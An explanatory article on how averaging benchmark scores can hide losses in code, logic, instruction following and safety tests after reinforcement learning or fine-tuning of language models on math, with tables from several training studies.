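# Averaging across benchmarks: how overall scores hide losses in math, code and logic

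## What an average benchmark score is

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks. Each benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring them, and it gives each model one score. Papers and public rankings often combine the scores from many benchmarks into a single number, usually the plain average. This is the main number developers report when they announce that a new training method has improved a model. The average can rise even if the model got worse at programming, because gains in mathematics can outweigh the loss.

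### Items, scores and suites

Each problem in a benchmark is called an item. In the simplest case, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the benchmark score is the percentage of right answers. Benchmarks that a paper reports together form a suite, and those that test the same kind of skill, such as math, code or logic, form a domain. For example, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a suite of 18 benchmarks in four domains: math, coding, knowledge and planning, and general capabilities.

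Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt. For programming, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) defines it as the fraction of problems for which the model wrote a program that passed all the tests. A score based on one attempt per item is unreliable on a short benchmark, so researchers often sample several answers and average the results. If a model gets c out of n attempts at an item right, its estimated pass@1 on that item is c/n, so 8 correct attempts out of 32 give 0.25. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) gives a general formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and c/n is the case k = 1.

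Researchers choose how many attempts to sample by habit and budget. Cheng and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem on one short contest test, ten on a coding test and three on a math test with 500 problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses 32 answers per question on all four of its math tests, long or short. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes standard practice as a single deterministic attempt on the larger math tests and an average over 16 attempts on those with 30 or 40 problems.

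Some benchmarks use other scoring rules. In Cheng and colleagues' suite, one coding benchmark reports the share of test cases passed, and a reading benchmark uses F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. These scores all run from 0 to 100, so it is easy to average them without noticing that they measure different things.

### The tests that recur

MATH500 is a random sample of 500 high-school competition problems from the test set of the MATH dataset. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems in seven subjects and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference, after some tidying of notation. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) created the sample by moving the other 4,500 test problems into its training data. Strong models can barely improve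 on MATH500, since the top score on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page is 99.4%. The smaller models with which many training experiments start can still improve. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, solved 75.5% of the problems when Cheng and colleagues tested it.

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students. According to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs it, students get three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions, so the AIME 2024 benchmark has 30 items, each worth 3.3 points. In CountDown, the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using every number exactly once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, classify CountDown as math, although it tests following a rule just as much. Their starting Qwen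 model scored 1.05% on it, and they found from reading its answers that it struggled to use every number exactly once.

The coding benchmarks all run the model's program against test cases. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 Python problems by hand, because models train on public code repositories, which already contain solutions to many existing problems. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what the function should do. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), introduced by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 short tasks that an entry-level programmer could solve, each with three test cases. LiveCodeBench is harder. Jain and colleagues take its problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and record the date of each, so that a tester can exclude problems that a model might have seen in training.

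Knights-and-Knaves puzzles describe people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model has to work out from their statements who is which. *ZebraLogic* (2025) consists of 1,000 logic grid puzzles of adjustable complexity, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. These are also called zebra puzzles or Einstein's riddles (*Logic.py*, 2025). IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Cheng and colleagues score it by the share of individual instructions the model followed, under strict checking.

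### Before and after training

"Base model" has two meanings. Often it refers to a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a training experiment, it means the model the run starts from, whether or not someone has already tuned it to follow instructions. Cheng and colleagues use the second meaning. Their two base models are Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which its developer had already tuned. The two belong to different families, which are sets of models from one developer that share a line of pretraining, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

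The two kinds of further training that matter most here are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards. In SFT, the model learns to imitate worked answers. Cheng and colleagues used 40,000 worked math answers, all written by a larger Qwen model. This kind of RL needs no worked answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or, for coding tasks, runs the code. In the simplest scheme, a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

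Cheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used GRPO, an RL algorithm that grades each attempt at a problem against a group of attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The two right attempts are above that average and the six wrong ones are below it, so the update makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

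Researchers measure the effect of a training intervention by running the same benchmarks on the model before and after. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base by RL on 10,000 math problems, and its MATH500 score rose from 56.4% to 76.0%. The change, or delta, is the score after minus the score before, here +19.6 percentage points. The relative increase is 35%, so it helps to check which of the two figures a paper reports. A fall in score is called a regression, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

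If the prompt wording or sampling settings differ between the two runs, the difference in scores includes their effect as well as that of the training. Li and colleagues used the same sampling settings and answer length limit for all their models, and put the test questions in the prompt template they had used in training.

### Two ways to average

Take a suite of m benchmarks with scores s₁, s₂, …, sₘ. The benchmark mean counts every benchmark equally:

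benchmark mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

The other common average takes two steps. First average the scores within each domain, which gives one domain mean per domain. Then average those. With p domains, whose domain means are d₁, d₂, …, dₚ:

mean of domain means = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₚ) / p

The benchmark mean gives each of the m benchmarks a weight of 1/m. The mean of domain means gives each of the p domains a weight of 1/p, split equally among its benchmarks. These weights are the same only when every domain has the same number of benchmarks, and then the two averages are equal. Neither average depends on the number of items in a benchmark, so AIME, with 30 problems, counts as much as MATH500, with 500, if both are in the same domain.

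An invented suite with three math tests and one code test shows how far apart the two can come out:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math test A | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Math test B | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Math test C | 16 | 22 | +6 |
| Code test | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Benchmark mean | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Mean of domain means | 52 | 50 | −2 |

The benchmark mean is (70 + 40 + 16 + 62) / 4 = 47 before training and (78 + 50 + 22 + 50) / 4 = 50 afterwards. To get the mean of domain means, we first average the math scores, which rise from 42 to 50, and then average that result with the single code score, which falls from 62 to 50. This gives (42 + 62) / 2 = 52 before training and (50 + 50) / 2 = 50 afterwards. The same scores therefore show a gain of 3 points by the first average and a loss of 2 by the second. Both figures are correct, but the benchmark mean gives math three times as much weight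 as code, while the mean of domain means weights them equally. Hardly anyone would choose a three-to-one ratio on purpose, and here it results from how many math tests happened to be available.

Published tables use various names for the benchmark mean. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) has a row labeled "Macro Avg", which is an equal-weight mean over eight math benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter model averages 38.03 before RL and 55.51 after it. Li and colleagues print an "All Avg" over seven benchmarks next to separate means for math, code and puzzles. Cheng and colleagues print all 18 scores for every model but no average.

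### Why people average, and what it costs

A single average makes models easier to compare and results easier to report in an abstract. A training run saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and developers have to pick one. With eighteen separate scores, the choice is clear only if one checkpoint wins on all eighteen, whereas a mean ranks any two checkpoints unless they tie. A leaderboard also needs a way to order models from many developers. Averaging reduces noise too. With one attempt per item, a single lucky answer on AIME raises the AIME score by 3.3 points but raises a mean over eight benchmarks by only 0.4.

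*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, calls the use of aggregate metrics understandable because they show performance "at a glance" and make systems easy to compare. It also notes that tight page limits at AI conferences discourage more detailed reporting. Its objection is that an aggregate hides where a system fails. Its main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but got women with darker skin wrong 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin wrong 0.8% of the time. The article adds that the same program's accuracy would be much higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces. An overall score therefore depends on the mix of test cases as well as on the system.

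Burnell and colleagues saw the same problem in language model benchmarks. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, combined results from all of them into one overall score. A simple average like this treats every task as equally important, so understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues observed that researchers seldom explain or even consider such choices. A system that is better overall can still be worse in places that matter. One AI system beat six radiologists at breast cancer screening on the overall measure but missed several cancers that all six had caught. Outsiders can rarely check for such cases because few researchers publish results item by item. An analysis cited in the article found that 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported theirs. The remedies Burnell and colleagues proposed start with publishing breakdowns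 and item-level results.

When a system is tested before and after training, the change in its benchmark mean equals the mean of the changes on the individual benchmarks. If the mean of four benchmarks rises by 3 points, the four changes add up to 12. In the invented suite they were +8, +10, +6 and −12, but they could also have been +3 on every test, or +12 on one and 0 on the rest. Without the individual scores, a reader can conclude only that at least one benchmark went up.

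## Training experiments that raise one skill and lower another

Researchers train a model on one kind of problem and test it on several others to see what losses a rising mean can hide. Li and colleagues used RL to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on math, code and logic puzzles, separately and in every combination, and tested each copy on the same seven benchmarks. Training on math and puzzles together raised the mean of the seven scores by 16.86 points but lowered the mean of the two code scores by 22.56 points.

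### Three domains and seven benchmarks

The math data were 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection, and 10,000 CountDown problems. The code data were about 12,000 programming tasks with test cases. For puzzles, Li and colleagues used 5,400 Knights-and-Knaves problems and 2,400 logic grid puzzles from Logic Puzzle Baron. The grid puzzles came without solutions, so they used solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The reward was 1 or 0, except on the grid puzzles, where it was the share of cells the model filled in correctly. At the start the model hardly ever completed a whole grid, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

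The benchmarks were MATH500, AIME 2024 and CountDown for math, HumanEval and MBPP for code, and Knights-and-Knaves and ZebraLogic for puzzles. Before training, the base model averaged 22.48 on math, 67.46 on code, 9.07 on puzzles and 31.50 across all seven. The table shows how many points each average changed after training.

| Training data | Math | Code | Puzzles | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
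| Math | +25.00 | −3.23 | +13.35 | +13.61 |
| Puzzles | +6.99 | +3.89 | +52.91 | +19.22 |
| Code | −3.31 | +6.49 | +13.48 | +4.28 |
| Math + puzzles | +27.24 | −22.56 | +40.71 | +16.86 |
| Puzzles + code | +9.58 | +7.42 | +46.08 | +19.39 |
| Math + code | +24.74 | +7.60 | +16.27 | +17.42 |
| Math + puzzles + code | +27.27 | +6.17 | +40.66 | +25.07 |

The largest gains are on CountDown and Knights-and-Knaves, where the model had trained on the same kind of problem. Puzzle training raised the Knights-and-Knaves score from 17.86 to 89.29, which accounts for more than half of that run's gain in the overall mean.

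The code loss in the math-and-puzzles run was not predictable from the first two rows. Training on math data alone lowered the code mean by 3.23 points, and training on puzzle data alone raised it by 3.89. With both, HumanEval rose slightly at first and then fell steeply, from 70.12 before training to 25.00 at the end, or 74 fewer problems solved out of 164. MBPP was 64.80 both before and after training, so the whole loss in the code mean comes from HumanEval.

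Including code data prevented the loss. All four runs that included it raised the code mean by 6 to 8 points. The run trained on all three domains had the best overall mean, 56.57, but its puzzle mean was 12 points lower than that of the run trained only on puzzles.

The rows also differ in the amount of data and the training settings. A combined run trained on more problems than either of its parts, and Li and colleagues used their math settings whenever a run included math. Those settings allowed answers twice as long as in the puzzle runs but made only 12 passes through the data instead of 25. The experiment shows that code skill can fall a great deal while the mean rises, but these differences make it weaker evidence about how much of the loss came from the mix of data.

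### Losses inside a domain

Separate means for math, code and puzzles show more than one overall mean, but they can also hide a loss. When Li and colleagues trained the base model only on DeepScaleR, a math dataset, HumanEval rose from 70.12 to 82.00 and MBPP fell from 64.80 to 39.20, although both benchmarks test short Python programs. The code mean fell by about 7 points, which hides both the gain and the much larger loss. Someone who used only one of these benchmarks would conclude that math training helps programming or seriously harms it, depending on which one they chose.

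The model trained on CountDown alone and the model trained on DeepScaleR have almost the same average over seven scores (36.98 and 36.96), but their scores on individual benchmarks differ widely. The CountDown model scored 23.78 on HumanEval, compared with 82.00 for the DeepScaleR model, and 76.61 on CountDown, compared with 0.04.

The puzzle mean can also hide losses. Li and colleagues concluded that math training improves puzzle solving, and the puzzle mean rose in all their math runs. They repeated these runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the same model. After training on both math sets, its Knights-and-Knaves score rose from 10.14 to 26.86, but its ZebraLogic score fell from 31.50 to 24.64. ZebraLogic also fell by about 2 points after training on either set alone. The base model's ZebraLogic score could not have fallen this much, because it started at 0.27.

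Printed averages can also be wrong. Li and colleagues print a code mean of 62.60 for the instruct model trained on Knights-and-Knaves, but the two scores beside it, 74.39 and 62.80, average 68.60. The loss on code is therefore 4.27 points rather than 10.27, and again all of it is on HumanEval. They also give two different AIME scores, 20.00 and 10.00, for the base model trained on the same puzzles. That is a difference of three problems, so a change of one or two problems on AIME means little in this experiment.

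### Code training on the base and instruct versions

Training on code made the base model worse at most other things and the instruct model better. These are the scores outside code, before and after:

| Benchmark | Base | Change | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.40 → 50.80 | −5.6 | 69.00 → 72.00 | +3.0 |
| CountDown | 1.05 → 0.04 | −1.0 | 24.35 → 22.59 | −1.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 → 6.67 | −3.3 | 13.33 → 16.67 | +3.3 |
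| Knights-and-Knaves | 17.86 → 13.85 | −4.0 | 10.14 → 17.57 | +7.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.27 → 31.24 | +31.0 | 31.50 → 32.14 | +0.6 |
| Mean of the five | 17.12 → 20.52 | +3.4 | 29.66 → 32.19 | +2.5 |

The base model got worse on four of the five benchmarks and the instruct model on one. But the base model's mean score rose more, because of its large gain on ZebraLogic.

Every RL run on the base model, whatever the training data, raised its ZebraLogic score from 0.27 to at least 18, so it is unlikely that the model learned to solve logic grids from programming tasks. More plausibly, the untrained model seldom wrote its solutions in a form the scoring program could read, and any RL training fixed this. On other tests, Li and colleagues found the opposite problem when they read the base model's answers after code training. The formats were inconsistent, which kept the scoring program from extracting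 the answers. They suggest that the rigid structure of the code data had made the model's output less flexible. The model may therefore have lost some of its points on MATH500 for correct answers that the program didn't count.

### More domains and larger models

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a collection of 92,000 RL training problems in six domains: math, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a piece of code does without running it). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and on all 18,000 together, and tested the resulting models on 13 tasks.

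Math, code and science scores improved even when the training data came from another domain. Logic, simulation and table scores rose much less unless the model had trained on that domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because Qwen had seen a lot of math, code and science in pretraining, so almost any RL brought out skills it already had. Training on other domains raised scores more on easier math and code tests, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, than on harder ones, such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. Models trained on the mixed set did about as well on each task as models trained on the set made for that task, and sometimes better.

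These results are more encouraging than those from the math-and-puzzles run, but the design makes losses hard to see. Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each run with the best average across tasks, which tends to exclude checkpoints where a skill has collapsed. They also colored their results chart by where each run fell between the worst and best scores on a task, so the coldest color marks the worst run, whether or not it scored below the untrained model.

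In another comparison, they trained the 7B model for 200 steps on either the full range of math problems or a filtered set of mostly hard ones. Training on the hard set gave higher scores on all three math tests, by 2.8 points on MATH500, 6.3 on AMC (a contest for school students that is easier than AIME) and 5.9 on AIME. Its HumanEval score was 9.2 points lower, at 73.1 compared with 82.3. On two tests with questions about tables, it scored 3.0 points lower on HiTab and 3.5 points higher on MultiHiertt, the harder of the two. LiveCodeBench scores were nearly the same.

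Training on the hard set gives an average score 0.8 points higher across all seven tests, so a developer choosing by the mean would pick it and lose 9 points on HumanEval. During the run on hard problems, accuracy collapsed on HumanEval after about 100 steps and on HiTab after about 150. The published scores are the best from the first 200 steps, so the final model may have performed worse than those scores.

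Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on math problems from the GURU dataset, running each configuration three times. Scores rose on math tests outside the training set and stayed about level on HumanEval, a coding test, and on a set of science questions. On 200 Zebra logic puzzles, the larger models got worse as training went on, most clearly the 14-billion-parameter versions. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive math training may interfere with the reasoning such puzzles need. They show the decline only as a curve, so its size is uncertain.

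This fits the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the instruct model also lost points on ZebraLogic after every math run. A model has to be able to solve some of these puzzles before math training can make it worse at them, so experiments on small, untuned models will tend to miss this kind of loss.

Similar losses occur when developers train a model for general use. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report on training an 8-billion-parameter model, describes an RL stage with a lot of math data, during which the overall average rose from 60.99 to 61.85. MATH-500 rose by 2.60 points and IFEval by 3.88, while the logic benchmark AutoLogi fell from 81.08 to 78.14. The report calls the stage a reliable but incremental improvement, which fairly describes the average but not the logic score.

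Gains in one language can also come with losses in others. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 48.69 to 84.76 and the score on IFEval, which tests English instruction following, by 16.45 points. Scores fell on six other benchmarks, four of which tested question answering or instruction following in Indian languages, though the score on another test of translated instructions rose by 12.36 points.

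### The order of training

Developers often train a model on one domain after another, and the order can matter as much as the choice of domains. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each from math, science, logic and a mixed set of puzzles. They tested math on MATH500, science on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice questions written by specialists) and logic on Knights-and-Knaves.

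A model trained only on science scored 38.3 on GPQA. After further training on math, its score dropped to 25.4, about what guessing among four options would give. Training on math first and then science gave 40.8. The science-first order also led to a lower math score, 77.8 on MATH500 compared with 83.3. Science training lowered the logic score in either order, by 5.1 points when science came second and 7.6 when it came first.

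Three domains can be trained in six orders. The table shows the orders with the best and worst average scores, along with a run on all three domains mixed. The first row comes from three models, each trained and tested on one domain.

| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per domain | 82.76 | 38.28 | 88.14 | 69.73 |
| Logic, then math, then science | 84.00 | 36.67 | 87.31 | 69.33 |
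| Science, then math, then logic | 78.24 | 26.97 | 63.80 | 56.34 |
| All three mixed | 80.44 | 40.00 | 95.37 | 71.94 |

Yang and colleagues give the mean in the second row as 69.99, but the three scores average 69.33. With the correct mean, this order scores slightly below the three specialized models instead of slightly above them.

In the worst order, the model trained on logic last, yet it scored 24 points lower on logic than a model trained only on logic. Simple forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because no later training could have overwritten what the model learned about logic. The earlier stages seem to have made logic harder to learn. Yang and colleagues do not claim to know why, and they tested only one small model.

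Mixing the data gave the best average, but the mixed model scored 2.3 points lower on math than the math-only model and 3.6 points lower than the best sequence. A developer who cared mainly about math would therefore choose a different model.

Some developers still prefer to train in stages and arrange them to limit the damage. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a pipeline that moves from general skills, such as following instructions, to specialized ones, such as math and code, since general training at the end could overwrite the specialized skills. Its developers also removed math and programming prompts from the stage that trained on human preferences. They expect forgetting mainly where two stages reward opposite behavior on similar prompts, for example short answers in one and detailed steps in the other. The follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), adds a stage partway through that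 combines the skills of several specialized models into one model to reduce losses from the earlier stages.

### Imitating answers or earning rewards

All these experiments used RL. SFT on the same math problems can harm other skills more than RL does. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept those with the right final answer. For RL, they used only the answers, to determine the reward.

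They tested on twelve benchmarks in three groups of four: math, other reasoning (science, code, planning and medical questions) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation or following instructions. The table shows the average for each group. The SFT model here learned from long solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in its "thinking" mode.

| Benchmarks | Before | After SFT | After RL |
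|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| All twelve | 34.5 | 38.7 | 52.7 |

SFT raised the overall mean by 4.2 points, although seven of the twelve scores fell. IFEval dropped from 69.2 to 42.3, and MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, dropped from 67.7 to 38.2. RL raised all twelve scores, though IFEval rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Huan and colleagues print the RL model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores in that category average 51.0, which is the figure in the table.

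The rise in the SFT model's average for other reasoning is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from ACPBench, a planning benchmark, where the score went from 10.7 to 68.6. After SFT on math, the model was worse at programming, where its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7 to 21.9, and at the medical questions.

To find out why the methods differed, Huan and colleagues measured how far each had moved the model from its starting point. One measure was KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token and is zero if they are identical. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for a second SFT model, which had learned from shorter solutions. In one example, where the user asks for an email to a boss, RL changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the answer and SFT changed 158, including many instances of "Wait"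 and "Alternatively", which are typical of long math solutions.

This supports the idea that RL disturbs other skills less, because it trains the model on its own answers instead of someone else's. But the SFT model may not have lost all the knowledge those points represent. Its score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up information, fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A score that low could also mean that the model answered in a form the scoring program did not recognize.

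Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models using an index of how far gains in math carry over to other tasks. RL models scored higher than SFT models. A later paper, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), disputes that SFT itself causes the weaker transfer. It finds that the outcome depends on the training process, the data and the model's capability. When trained on the same long solutions, stronger models improved across many domains, while weaker ones gained little or got worse, sometimes even on math. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compares the two methods on twelve tasks outside math but summarizes the results by their average, which can hide losses on individual tasks.

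### Math training that improved code

Training on math does not always make a model worse at code. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on about 49,000 math problems and then on about 8,500 programming problems. Both started as distilled models, which had already learned by SFT from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

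| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after math | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 |
| 7B, after code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 14B, start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 14B, after math | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| 14B, after code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 |

Math training raised the LiveCodeBench score by 6.8 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger. Scores rose on every programming topic, most of all on those that involve math, such as counting and combinatorics. Training on code afterwards raised LiveCodeBench scores further and changed the AIME scores by at most 1 point in either direction. Chen, Yang and colleagues averaged scores over 64 answers per AIME problem and estimated the standard error on AIME 2024 at 0.7 points, so these changes are about the size of the noise. This is strong evidence that a model can be trained on math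 and then on code without losing skill at either.

They contrast this with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a model trained on math by SFT alone, which scored 76.3 on AIME 2024 but only 19.3 on LiveCodeBench. Because the two models had different training histories, this comparison is weaker evidence than scores from one model before and after the same training.

Huan and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained a model on math with RL. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, although the training data contained no programming problems. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on math raised the score on HumanEval, which tests easier programs, by 24.4 points from 58.5, about as much as RL on general chat prompts did. Every run in that study improved every math and code benchmark, but the runs differed in open-ended writing and conversation. Runs with nearly the same accuracy on math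 and code scored anywhere from 29.9 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's replies with those of another model. Whether anyone notices a trade-off therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested only math and code, so their results don't show how training affected logic puzzles or instruction following.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious explanation is the training data. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, code scores held up whenever the training included code, and mixed data also worked well in the experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. But Chen, Yang and colleagues saw gains in code after a training stage with no code data, so including every skill in the training data is a good precaution but isn't always necessary.

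The starting checkpoint may matter more. A distilled model has already been trained to write long solutions and state answers in a consistent way, whereas a model fresh from pretraining has to learn this during RL. Li and colleagues tested this directly by running the same training on base and instruct versions of a model. After CountDown training, the base model's code mean fell from 67.46 to 29.59, while the instruct model's fell only from 72.87 to 70.54. They take this as a sign that earlier SFT makes RL more robust, but their other math runs don't support that. DeepScaleR training lowered the code mean of both versions by about 7 points, and training on the two math sets together lowered it by 5.4 points for the instruct model and 3.2 for the base model.

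Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. LiveCodeBench's contest problems require the kind of careful reasoning that contest math also trains, while the big losses are on the simpler HumanEval and MBPP. In the comparison by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, hard math data lowered HumanEval by 9.2 points and LiveCodeBench by 0.4. The small LiveCodeBench loss is weak evidence that difficult skills are safer, because the model scored only 11.1 there with the easier data, which left little room for a drop. The large gain on HumanEval in *Where and What to Reward?* shows that math training need not harm simple programming.

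Answer format could explain many of the oddest results. Li and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt for MBPP and none in the one for HumanEval, which may be one reason the two similar benchmarks moved in opposite directions. When they changed only the prompt template for one of their trained models, its MBPP score rose from 51.80 to 64.40. Answer format may also have affected the science results of Yang and colleagues. Their untrained model scored about 10% on GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a readable choice, and learning to do so probably accounts for part of its later gain. Such failures matter to a user whose software has to read the answers, but they are much easier to fix than a lost ability to reason.

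Whether a score rises or falls also depends on the reward and on how long the model has trained when it is tested. When Li and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions to the logic grids, training collapsed and the base model's MATH500 score fell from 56.4 to 41.8. When they gave credit for partly correct grids, training on the same puzzles raised the score from 56.4 to 69.0. In the math-and-puzzles run, the HumanEval score rose before it fell, so a test early in training would have shown a gain. Chen, Yang and colleagues' 7B model instead got worse at math at first, because they had limited the length of its answers, and it needed between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps to recover.

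## The same training applied to different base models

The experiments above differ in too many ways to show how much the base model matters by itself. A few research groups have tested this by giving several base models the same training. In the most detailed comparison, by Cheng and colleagues, two models' scores moved in opposite directions on half of the benchmarks.

### Math training on Qwen and Gemma

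Cheng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems. Both runs lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The 18 benchmarks include OMEGA, which tests math, CodeContests and DELTA, which test programming, and HEAD-QA, which consists of exam questions for healthcare specialists. ToolUse requires the model to call a software tool in a fixed format. The safety tests WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure how accurately a model refuses harmful requests.

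| Benchmark | Qwen | Change | Gemma | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | +11.9 | 80.9 → 82.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | +18.8 | 25.9 → 28.4 | +2.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 25.2 | +11.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 | +4.4 |
| OMEGA | 11.4 → 17.7 | +6.3 | 14.0 → 13.8 | −0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 → 35.3 | +5.9 | 30.5 → 30.8 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 → 23.6 | +2.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 | −3.4 |
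| DELTA | 11.4 → 11.2 | −0.2 | 9.6 → 13.9 | +4.3 |
| GPQA | 42.4 → 47.3 | +4.9 | 38.1 → 35.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | +11.8 | 69.3 → 65.0 | −4.3 |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 → 37.0 | +0.9 | 39.2 → 38.7 | −0.5 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | −8.2 | 43.3 → 52.6 | +9.3 |
| Science | 42.2 → 46.4 | +4.2 | 36.7 → 32.5 | −4.2 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 53.6 | +41.8 | 52.3 → 78.6 | +26.3 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | −6.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 | −1.2 |
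| HaluEval | 35.8 → 29.1 | −6.7 | 61.2 → 60.2 | −1.0 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | +13.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 | −8.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 29.4 → 21.0 | −8.4 | 27.3 → 25.6 | −1.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 → 66.3 | −7.7 | 77.1 → 75.9 | −1.2 |
| Mean change | | +5.3 | | +1.2 |
| Benchmarks that fell | | 6 | | 11 |

Both means rose, although Gemma got worse on 11 of the 18 benchmarks and its mean would have fallen slightly without CoQA.

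Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on nine benchmarks. On OMEGA, DELTA and HEAD-QA, at least one of the two changes is smaller than a point and could easily be noise. The changes on the other six are harder to dismiss as noise, since both models moved by more than 2 points. Qwen improved and Gemma got worse on CodeContests, GPQA, ACPBench, Science and MC-TACO, and the reverse happened on ToolUse.

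Cheng and colleagues also drew 1,024 answers per problem on GPQA and CodeContests, with slightly different sampling settings, which provides a check on two of these results. Gemma's loss on GPQA shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4, so it may not be real. On CodeContests, Qwen still gained 6.1 points and Gemma still lost 2.0. ToolUse is probably a small test. All its scores match whole numbers of prompts out of 97, which would make Qwen's loss eight prompts and Gemma's gain nine.

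Both models lost points on IFEval, HaluEval and the two safety tests, and Qwen lost much more. After it was trained only on math, its WildJailbreak score fell from 29.4 to 21.0 and its WildGuardTest score from 74.0 to 66.3.

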